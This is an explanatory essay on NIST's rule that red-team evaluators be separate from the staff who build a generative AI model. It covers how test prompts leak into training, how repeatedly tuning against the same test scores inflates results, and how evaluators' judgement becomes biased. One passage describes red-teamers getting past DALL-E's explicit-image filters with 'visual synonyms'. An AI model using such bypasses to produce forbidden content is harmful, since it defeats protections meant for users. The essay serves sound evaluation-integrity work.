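# Keeping red-team evaluators separate from the staff who build an AI model

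## The rule and the roles it separates

Red teaming is a structured exercise in which people or automated tools try to make an AI system behave badly, to find its flaws. Companies that build generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, use it to look for harmful behaviour before releasing a model, and often again afterwards. A common piece of advice is that the people who run the exercise should not be the people who build the model. The clearest statement of this advice is one line in a table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gives no reasons for it.

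Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company picks requests that the model should refuse, writes the answers it should give instead, and trains the model on them. She also runs the red-team test of those refusals. She writes the instructions, invites twenty volunteers to attack the chatbot, decides which of its answers count as failures, and saves the transcripts on the drive that holds her training data. She may be entirely honest, and she will probably fix what she finds faster than anyone else could. But she can train the model on the same prompts that will test it next month, she is judging her own work, and she holds whatever the volunteers typed about themselves.

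She is both a member of the development staff and an evaluator. Development staff choose training data for the model under test, train it, tune it or build safeguards into it. Evaluators design, run or score the exercise. Her volunteers are participants, who write prompts or give judgements, whether or not the company employs them.

### What the action asks

The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2024, applies NIST's general framework for AI risk to generative AI (GAI) and consists largely of tables of suggested actions. In action MS-1.3-003, NIST asks an organisation to check that the people who conduct its structured human feedback exercises are "not directly involved in system development tasks for the same ...". The framework is voluntary, and NIST notes that some actions will not apply to a given organisation, so a company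 that lets its tuning engineer run the red team breaks no NIST rule.

The action covers impact assessments and other evaluations as well as red teaming, and an appendix on what NIST calls structured public feedback adds focus groups, surveys, small user studies and field tests. Read literally, the action would bar a product team from running a user study on its own chatbot, though many software teams routinely run such studies. It cannot forbid evaluators and developers from talking to each other, since NIST says red teaming often happens in collaboration with developers.

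Deciding who "conducts" an exercise is harder than it looks. The April 2024 draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) profile lists auditors, red teams and feedback participants as separate groups in an action on recruitment, so NIST presumably distinguishes taking part from being in charge. The difference is obvious in a large public exercise, where organisers give instructions and members of the public type prompts. In a team of five specialists, the same people may choose the targets, write the prompts and score the answers. NIST does not settle who counts as conducting an exercise, but a sensible reading includes anyone who designs, runs or scores it and excludes a developer who only enters some prompts while somebody else is in control.

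"Directly involved" is also open to interpretation. The engineer who trains the model is directly involved, and so is the one who builds a filter around it, because the wording refers to development of the system as a whole. It is less clear whether the term covers their manager, or the head of the division, who may set the launch date, approve the training budget and receive the red team's report without working on the model. Read literally, the rule allows an evaluator to report to the division head.

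The restriction covers only "the same GAI model", so an engineer who works on a company's image generator may run the red team for its chatbot. This helps small companies whose only skilled testers are also their developers. But companies commonly build a new model from an earlier one, and the new model may inherit refusals trained into the old one. NIST does not define "the same", so it is unclear whether the person who trained those refusals counts as having worked on the new model. A company that wants a meaningful separation would have to decide based on what the two models share, because product names are a poor guide to that.

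The action begins with "verify", so following it means checking that the roles are separate as well as separating them. NIST does not say who should do the check. Below the table, it lists eight kinds of work to which this group of actions is relevant, including AI development.

### MEASURE 1.3 and the Playbook

MS-1.3-003 is the third action under MEASURE 1.3, a subcategory of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. The framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each divided into subcategories. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments with the help of "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", independent assessors, or both. It also calls for consulting domain experts, users, affected communities and others outside the development team, as far as the organisation's risk tolerance makes this necessary.

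Under MEASURE 1.3 (2023), non-developers need only take part in the assessment, so a developer could still lead it. MS-1.3-003 (2024) does not allow that. But MEASURE 1.3 also covers past work, because it describes experts who "did not serve" as developers, while MS-1.3-003 covers only people's current work, because it describes people who "are not" involved in development. An engineer who moves from the tuning team to the testing team on Monday could therefore run the red team on Tuesday under MS-1.3-003, although she would not meet the description in MEASURE 1.3. An organisation that applies both gets a stronger rule than either provides alone.

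NIST also publishes a companion Playbook with suggestions for carrying out each subcategory. Its chapter on measurement, *Measure*, recommends separate testing teams "to enable independent decisions and course-correction for AI systems". It also recommends examining the incentives that testing processes give people to identify risks, and whether testers have the independence, stature and resources to do the work. These checks matter because a tester can have no part in development and still have little reason to report a serious fault in the last week before launch, for example if their bonus depends on the launch date.

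The idea is older than generative AI. The Playbook's references include the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the models banks use and the definition of independent verification in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware.

The Playbook comes closer than the profile to giving a reason for the separation. NIST writes that AI systems are brittle, that their failure modes are poorly described, and that they transfer badly outside the environment they were trained in. Assessors from outside the front-line development team help give a fuller picture of how a system performs. This is a reasonable argument for more viewpoints, but it does not require anyone to step aside. The engineer could get the viewpoints of ten colleagues from other departments and still run the exercise herself.

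### Three degrees of distance

An evaluator who does not develop the model may still have ties to the people who do. In first-party evaluation, the evaluator works for the same company as the developers but, for the purposes of MS-1.3-003, on a different team. In second-party evaluation, the company pays an outside contractor. Third-party evaluators take no payment from the developer or are otherwise independent of it. The usual example is a university researcher who tests a public chatbot.

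Any of these degrees of separation satisfies MS-1.3-003 and, because of its "and/or", MEASURE 1.3, so another team in the same company is enough. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST suggests policies for independent evaluations whose type and robustness are proportional to the risks the organisation has identified. A company with a more dangerous model therefore has some encouragement to use more independent evaluators, but there is no threshold above which an internal team is no longer sufficient.

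Evaluators who are more distant from a model's builders are more independent of them in method, management or money. A testing team inside the company may choose its own methods, but it answers to the same chief executive as the builders and draws on the same budget. A contractor has its own managers but still hopes the company will renew its contract. University researchers need neither the company's approval nor its money, though they may have only the access available to the public.

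Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call independent third-party evaluation "a cornerstone of AI accountability". They write about reporting flaws in AI systems after release, and they give several reasons for involving outsiders. Developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during its development. Outside researchers and users bring different knowledge, new approaches, speed, volume and independence. Only independence is a reason to separate evaluators from developers. The other reasons support having more people look for flaws, which a company could arrange through a large exercise under its own developers' control.

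Some evaluators don't fit neatly into any of the degrees. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including Anthropic's form on HackerOne and OpenAI's on Bugcrowd. Both platforms are known for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders for the flaws they find. A bounty hunter may take the developer's money without having agreed to do any particular job, and so falls somewhere between a contractor and an independent researcher.

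### From the April draft to the final text, and since

NIST posted the first public draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. NIST's published list of respondents includes Amazon, the American Bankers Association and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In the draft, the separation rule is MS-1.3-013, the last of thirteen actions under MEASURE 1.3. Its wording is identical to the final text, and the column that should show the relevant risks is empty.

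Three months later, the final version kept only three actions under MEASURE 1.3, including the separation rule. NIST moved some of the others; those on choosing use cases and on metrics for feedback exercises are now under MEASURE 1.1. It also softened one of the three that stayed, changing the suggestion that organisations "execute independent audit" to "engage in internal and external evaluations". NIST left the wording of the separation rule unchanged but added two risk labels, "Human-AI Configuration" and "Data Privacy".

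The two labels may reflect a considered view of what the separation is for, or NIST may have added them just to avoid leaving cells empty. The two published versions fit either explanation. MS-1.3-013 was one of seven draft actions, out of thirteen under MEASURE 1.3, that had no label, and NIST had asked commenters for feedback on the risks associated with certain actions. NIST also filled gaps in other tables. An action that recommends Dioptra, NIST's own testing environment, had no label in April and seven in July.

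NIST is revising the parent framework, but no new version of the framework or of the July 2024 profile seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics concerns the separation of evaluators from developers, although the action two lines above it, on defining demographic and other groups for public feedback, looks more likely to be affected. In June 2026 NIST still listed the profile as current guidance, and the Playbook is due for an update only after the framework. NIST's topic page on AI, originally published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

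### What the two labels mean

Data Privacy is the easier label to connect with the rule. In the final profile, NIST defines it as harm from the leakage, unauthorised use, disclosure or de-anonymisation of personal or sensitive data. The April definition included leakage, disclosure and de-anonymisation, but not use. The addition fits the engineer's case well, because if she trains the chatbot on her volunteers' transcripts, she puts their data to a use they may never have agreed to, even if nothing leaks and no stranger reads it. It is unclear whether NIST had such a case in mind. Its longer discussion of the risk covers models that memorise personal details from their training data or infer them, but not the people who take part in tests. NIST does address those people under MEASURE 2.2, the next set of actions in the profile, where it attaches the same label to suggestions on consent and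 anonymisation.

Human-AI Configuration is a much looser fit. NIST defines it as arrangements or interactions between a person and an AI system that lead the person to treat the system as human, distrust it without cause, rely on it too heavily or become emotionally entangled with it. Over-reliance is the closest match, because a developer who has watched her model improve for months may trust its answers more than she should and score them accordingly. But the worry is about how she judges her own work, which would apply to any product she built, while NIST's definition is about how people relate to AI systems.

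The draft definition would have served better because it included the mis-specification of goals or desired outcomes, and a team that sets its own test can easily mis-specify what counts as a pass. NIST dropped that part in the same revision that attached the label to MS-1.3-003. NIST also applies the label freely, including to documenting the instructions that red-teamers receive and to sharing test results with those who approve a release. The label often seems to mean little more than that people and their roles are involved.

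NIST describes the labels only as tags that link actions with relevant risks, and does not explain either of the two for this action. Any account of the reasons for MS-1.3-003, including the reasons that follow, is therefore a reconstruction. One of the strongest candidates, the risk that test material gets into the data from which a model learns, has no label. In a separate action on measuring bias, NIST suggests that organisations document any such "training/test data cross contamination". It does not connect the problem with who runs the test, although an engineer who holds both the prompts and the training data is an obvious way for it to happen.

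## How test findings leak into training and spoil later tests

An engineer who runs her own red team will want to fix what it finds. If a volunteer gets the chatbot to explain how to forge a prescription, she adds that request to her training data with a refusal as the answer, and the next version refuses it. The company wants this fix, but it makes the test misleading if she runs the same prompts again and gives the lower failure rate to whoever decides on the release. Because she trained the model on those requests, the new rate is poor evidence of how it will handle requests that nobody has tried yet.

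Google's safety guidance for developers separates development evaluations from assurance evaluations. The development team uses the first kind throughout training to compare the model with its launch criteria and check whether fixes have worked. Assurance evaluations are for governance and review. A group outside the development team runs them, usually at the end of a milestone or training run, with strict control of the datasets. Google also lists held-out data, meaning test prompts that development staff and the training process never see, as something to watch in assurance evaluations. Findings from development evaluations are meant to inform training, but leakage from an assurance evaluation spoils its result. One red-team exercise can serve both purposes if the company decides beforehand which findings go to developers and which stay sealed.

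Test material can reach a model in three ways. The prompts themselves can end up in the training data. Developers can keep adjusting the model until its test score improves, even without training on the prompts. Or someone who has read the prompts can write training examples that resemble them, perhaps without noticing. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, lists similar routes: samples with a common source in both training and test data, near-duplicates of test items, and repeated queries of the same test set. Its list covers leaks through data and scores but not through people's memory of the prompts.

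### Prompts in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. A script that gathers conversation logs for an engineer's next tuning run can easily pick up red-team transcripts stored on the same drive. How much this raises the model's score on later tests depends on how many copies the model learns from and at what stage of training.

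In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained dozens of small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Extra training on fresh text reduced the gain, and rewording the problems or changing their numbers eliminated it.

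This is mildly reassuring about a stray copy in a huge pretraining corpus, but less so about the engineer, who works on fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from a much smaller set of chosen examples. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on leaked test questions. They measured how much better each model did on the original questions than on paraphrases, and subtracted the same gap for a clean model. Training on the leaked questions widened the gap by about 19 percentage points on average, and a single pass over them widened it by 6. Models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no widening.

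Rewording old prompts does not reliably give a fresh test. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible values. Only a private record determined which value was right, so no amount of skill could reveal the answer. Singh then trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the records, so that only one version had seen the record for any given task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance level of 25%. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change to their structure.

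These results differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, probably because different things leaked. Schaeffer's small models memorised solutions word for word, which doesn't help when the numbers in a problem change. Singh's models learned a fact that was just as useful after the question was reworded. A trained refusal may carry over to rewordings in the same way. A model that has learned to refuse one request for a forged prescription will often refuse a paraphrase of it, which is a real improvement. But that is little evidence that it will refuse a request for a forged passport, and a company that retests with paraphrases will overestimate how far the fix extends. Similarly, Xiao and Cheng's paraphrase method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, and only a comparison with newly written questions detected them.

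Xiao and Cheng also found that contamination hardly affects rankings. Across 47 public models, rankings on the original questions and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination in these models is largely uniform, so all the scores rise together. Stable rankings matter less to a company deciding on a release, which typically compares its model with a fixed limit rather than with its rivals. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, contamination can still make an unsafe model appear to meet it, even when every model's score is inflated.

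The finding may not hold for newer models either, because the 47 models come from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that some recent base models (models that have only been pretrained) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When they gave no credit for the leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. Both findings can be true, since Xiao and Cheng's simulation suggests that rankings start to change noticeably once some models gain about 16 points more than others from contamination.

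The measured effect is sometimes small. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models for robots and similar devices, compares scores before and after removing overlapping test items, and on most benchmarks the difference is within 2.5 points. The developer checked its own model with its own methods for finding overlap, so the result deserves some caution.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, programming and general knowledge. *GuardNet* (2026), which is closer to red teaming, tested an existing classifier for detecting attacks on chatbots. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was perfect on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples it had not seen. The two sets also differ in content, so leakage may explain only part of the drop.

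### Tuning against the scores

Suppose the engineer keeps the prompts out of the training data and looks only at the scores. She has twenty checkpoints, saved versions of the model from different points in training. Each has a true failure rate of 10% on the kind of prompt she cares about, and she tests each on 500 of these prompts. She should see about 50 failures per checkpoint, though chance will vary the count. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of the checkpoints will show failure rates between 8.7% and 11.3%.

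She picks the checkpoint with the lowest score. If the errors are independent, the lowest of twenty such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, which puts it at about 7.5%. That checkpoint is no better than the other nineteen, and it would fail on about 50 of 500 new prompts, or 10%. The figure she reports is therefore about 2.5 points too low, even though she has hidden nothing and the model has never trained on a test prompt.

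In practice the errors are not independent, because all twenty checkpoints answer the same 500 prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. If the set happens to contain many easy prompts, every checkpoint looks better than it is by about the same amount. Choosing the lowest score exploits only the luck that differs between checkpoints. If their errors have correlation ρ, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the best-looking checkpoint would show about 9.2%. The engineer would need new prompts to detect the shared luck, because comparing checkpoints with each other cannot reveal it.

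Picking the best of twenty models by test score once is a mild case. A developer may then make twenty variations on the winner, score them on the same prompts, and continue for months. Adaptive overfitting occurs when repeated choices guided by one test set's scores produce improvement that does not carry over to new tests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, explains why this is worse in theory than a single choice. If a developer fixes k models in advance and scores them on n test items, the possible error grows only as √(log k / n), so it stays limited even with thousands of models. If each model depends on earlier scores, the bound is exponentially worse in k and guarantees nothing once k reaches n, which for a 500-prompt test means after 500 scored models.

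Choosing which test results to publish can raise a developer's score on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To test the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

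The scores of the identical copies differ by less than their margins of error, which are roughly 20 points either way. This does not weaken the finding, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores gains from that noise. The size of the gain from testing many variants is less certain, because the paper's summary of its simulations gives about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 from twenty. Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

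Their recommendations include having the Arena publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. A company's own red team could do a modest form of this by reporting how many versions of the model it scored on the same prompts, since a 7.5% failure rate should be interpreted differently after twenty tests than after one.

### The price of reusing a test set

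Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use a test set repeatedly without overfitting to it. Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set, the data kept back for testing. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can only ask the program for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, such as a failure rate. For each question the program does the following:

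- It calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout set.
- If they are close (within about one point, say, with some random noise added to the threshold), it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that her result holds up.
- If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget, B.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

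The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth as long as fewer than B of the analyst's results have overfitted the training data. This holds even if she chooses each question after seeing all the earlier answers. For m questions and a permitted probability of error β, the size of the holdout set must grow in proportion to ln(m/β)/τ², multiplied by roughly √B. Questions fixed in advance would also require the first factor, so adaptivity adds only the factor √B. Quadrupling the number of overfitted results that the program can handle therefore requires about twice as many test items. The number of questions can be exponentially large in the size of the holdout set, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method handles only quadratically many overfitted results.

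The theorem's constants are much less favorable than its growth rates. For the twenty checkpoints, with a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of error and a budget of one, the theorem's formula gives about 4.5 million prompts, whereas a standard bound for twenty questions fixed in advance gives about 1,300. Twenty volunteers will not produce anywhere near 4.5 million prompts, but proofs of this kind use generous constants, so a practical version would probably need far fewer.

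Human red teaming also fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. The theorem requires independent draws from one fixed population, but red-teamers try variations of an attack that has worked and move towards whatever the model is worst at. In a long conversation, each message depends on the model's previous answer, so there may be no fixed list of prompts to give to the next checkpoint. The theorem also requires that the analyst learn about the holdout set only through the program, but developers need to read the transcripts because a noisy failure rate doesn't show them what to fix.

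Another result in the same paper is more useful here because it makes no assumption about the population the data came from. If everything the analyst has learned about the test set fits into k bits, the chance that her next result is misleading rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A developer who hears only "pass" or "fail" has received one bit, which at most doubles that chance, while one who has read fifty transcripts has received thousands of bits. This is a reason to tell development staff as little as possible about a test that the company plans to reuse for a release decision.

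### Tests that survived heavy reuse

Some of the most heavily reused tests in machine learning have held up well. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) cites ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images on which researchers have reported hundreds of results. When other researchers collected new test images by the same procedure, the best models still did well on them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that scores generally fell on the new images, but that adaptive overfitting caused little or none of the drop. A new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting either.

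The evidence from Kaggle, a platform for data-analysis competitions, is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites its contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. But a large 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting there, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). The 2025 paper also analyzes automatic searches for the best training settings, which resemble the engineer's choice among checkpoints. About 60% of the searches showed no overfitting of this kind, and the rest showed at least some.

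Researchers have offered several explanations for the good results. Similar models make similar errors, so one is less likely to beat the others by luck, as with the correlated checkpoints. Developers often check only whether a new model beats the previous best, so they learn little from the many that do not. Tests with many possible answers are also harder to overfit.

A red-team test has less of this protection because its result is often just a pass or a failure and it uses few prompts. With 50,000 test items, the standard error for a 10% failure rate is about 0.13 points, a tenth of the figure for 500 prompts. The best of twenty checkpoints with that same true rate would show about 9.75% on the larger test, even if their errors were independent. Similarity between checkpoints still gives a red-team test some protection. On balance, tuning against the scores is probably a bigger problem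 for a red team's 500 prompts than it was for ImageNet, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### Training data written from memory

A developer who has read the test prompts can leak them into training without copying any text or transferring any files. When she writes new training examples, she will think of the attacks she has seen, and her examples will resemble them. A search for copied text will not detect this.

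A study of school mathematics gave an early sign that this matters. GSM8k is a public set of 8,500 problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, all written by people without help from language models. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. To check that it was no harder, they asked annotators to pick out the one new problem among five. The annotators were right 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

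Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. All these models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues thought the strongest ones might be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. It is unclear whether refusals work the same way.

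Contamination explained only part of the drop. Models that were more likely to produce the GSM8k questions word for word tended to do worse on the new ones, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen their final checkpoint by its benchmark score.

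More recent experiments support the explanation based on similar data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines semantic duplicates, items that ask the same thing in different words. They were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, even though its developers had tried hard to filter duplicates out. In controlled experiments, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. In a separate experiment, training on a realistic number of duplicates also improved accuracy on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data. The engineer's case is similar, because training on examples modelled on some of the red team's prompts could raise the score on the rest.

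Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on data that resembles a benchmark in general style. They fine-tuned the same model on three mixtures, in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly. Some of the gain may be ordinary contamination, since Arena users often repeat each other's prompts. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

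*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a control benchmark from the same domain, and a red team could do the same. If the engineer has written training examples about forged prescriptions, evaluators can test forged prescriptions alongside forged passports, which she has not worked on. A large improvement on prescriptions and none on passports would suggest that the fix is narrow. The comparison works only if she does not know which topic is the control.

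Access controls can prevent much of this by keeping developers from seeing the prompts. For example, in a pilot of double-blind evaluation at Google DeepMind (2026), the company could not see an outside evaluator's prompts. But access controls don't help with people who have already read the prompts for a good reason. An evaluator may spend March attacking a chatbot with forged doctors' letters, then join the tuning team in April and write training examples about forged doctors' letters. Neither MS-1.3-003 nor MEASURE 1.3 addresses whether evaluators later become developers.

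## How people judge systems they helped to build

Even if no test prompt leaks, a red-team result depends on human judgement. Someone has to choose which attacks to try and when to give up on them, then decide whether an answer counts as a failure, how severe the failure is, and whether to report it. When the engineer who trained a chatbot also runs its red team, she makes all of these decisions herself.

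A developer who red-teams a model she helped build may want it to pass because her bonus depends on the launch. She may also expect it to pass because she trained it to refuse the requests she is testing, and she may miss the same problems she missed while building it. A colleague from another team would probably have lower expectations of the model, but might have the same bonus and, with a similar education, some of the same blind spots.

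### Choosing attacks and giving up on them

A developer who has spent a month training a model to refuse requests for forged prescriptions will think of forged prescriptions when she plans the test. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a tool for intercepting unsafe actions by AI agents, uses the term "self-refereeing" for a similar problem, in which a benchmark tends to favour what a system does well because the same people built both. As a precaution, AgentTrust's developers kept rules that recognise made-up test addresses, such as evil.com, out of the version meant for real use. They also added a benchmark of 630 scenarios in categories that an earlier one had left out, though they could only fill the gaps they had noticed. They published everything so that others could dispute their labels.

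Colleagues who did not build the model may miss the same problems as those who did. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. It is a position paper and does not measure the effect. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also report in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red-teamers employed by AI companies have limited expertise in language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. If that is right, handing the exercise to another engineering team would satisfy MS-1.3-003 but leave most of the blind spots in place.

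In at least one case, outsiders found something that existing defences had missed. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), red-teamers got past the filters against sexually explicit images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, with "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. The case doesn't show that OpenAI's own developers would have missed the problem if they had spent the same time looking for it.

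The decision to stop testing matters most for rare failures. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in 200, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it work in 20 attempts and about a 92% chance in 500. An engineer who trained the model against this attack may well stop after 20 refusals, because they seem to confirm that the training worked. An outsider who doesn't expect the model to refuse has less reason to stop there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the number of attack rounds among the factors that can significantly change a red team's results, along with the team's composition, its instructions and the tools available to the model. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

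Incentives can also affect the scope of a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Evaluators who did not build the model can also face this pressure.

### Counting failures

Many answers are neither clear failures nor clear refusals. A chatbot may decline to write a forged prescription but then list everything a real one contains. An engineer who trained the chatbot to refuse sees the refusal and may count the answer as a pass, whereas a pharmacist might call it a failure.

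Medicine has the best evidence on how much such judgements shift, because clinical trials often use blinded assessors, who do not know which treatment a patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) has usable data from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes required some judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

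The main measure was the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. Odds ratios from non-blinded assessors were on average 36% lower than those from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). If blinded assessments gave a treatment an odds ratio of 0.50, non-blinded assessments would have given it about 0.32. Few errors were needed to produce this bias, since reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in a trial would have removed it.

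The raw counts are more relevant to red teaming than the odds ratios, because leniency towards both treatment groups partly cancels out in an odds ratio, whereas the engineer reports a single failure rate for a single model. Non-blinded assessors recorded 984 treatment failures where blinded assessors recorded 1,335, or 26% fewer. The shortfall was 35% among patients who received the experimental treatment and 18% among the others. If the engineer's chatbot fails on 35 of 500 prompts (7%) and she misses 35% of those failures, she will report 23 failures (4.6%), and the model will pass a 5% limit. The medical counts are simple totals from very different trials, so they show that an error of this size is possible but don't predict her error rate.

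It is also unclear whether the bias is specific to builders. Two of the researchers scored how involved each non-blinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work. The bias had no significant association with that score (P = 0.60), but with 21 trials, the study could easily have missed a real association. The study compared assessors who knew which treatment was given with assessors who did not, so it is better evidence for hiding information from graders than for replacing them.

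### A larger study that found no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, reached a different result with far more data. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses (analyses that combine several trials of similar treatments). Within each meta-analysis, they compared blinded trials with non-blinded ones. For the blinding of assessors who judged subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means that non-blinded trials made treatments look better. More subjective outcomes did not clearly show more bias.

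Hróbjartsson is also the last author of this study, and the researchers write that the result surprised them. They suggest that blinding may matter less than most people believe, or that their method may have missed its effect. MetaBLIND compares different trials with each other, and trials that skip blinding may differ in other ways. They may, for example, be more practical trials in which treatments work less well, which would hide the bias. However, the researchers think most such differences would exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding, so confounding does not easily explain the result. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) had already found the same difference between methods. Four earlier studies that compared different trials gave a combined ratio of 1.01, while studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors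 within the same trial found clear bias.

For red teaming, the comparisons within trials deserve more weight, because both assessors judge the same patients, just as two graders can judge the same transcripts. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, also considers this design more reliable. Such trials are rare, though, and may not be typical. The two results also conflict less than they appear to, since an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14% would fit within the ranges of both studies. Because MetaBLIND measured odds ratios, it could not detect equal leniency towards both groups, the error that would matter most in a red team's failure rate.

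Research on drug side effects is closer to red-teaming because it also involves looking for harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no difference between those with blinded outcome assessors and those without, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07). Blinding the doctors and nurses who gave the treatment did seem to matter. In an analysis that excluded trials with no recorded harms, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower when they knew who was receiving the drug, possibly because they influence which symptoms anyone looks for or writes down. In a red team, the person who chooses the attacks has a similar influence, so blinding only the graders may miss an important source of bias.

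### Rating severity and writing the report

Once an answer counts as a failure, someone has to rate how serious it is, usually on a scale. An experiment with forensic experts shows how easily loyalty can shift such ratings. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

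The deception was mild. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer spent about 15 minutes talking to the experts as if he represented one side, then left them to work. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has a conventional threshold of 30, the prosecution group scored each of the three main cases an average of about three points higher than the defence group did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, whereas ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was not real. When the researchers later showed the experts their scores, most thought that other kinds of experts were vulnerable to this bias, rather than their own kind.

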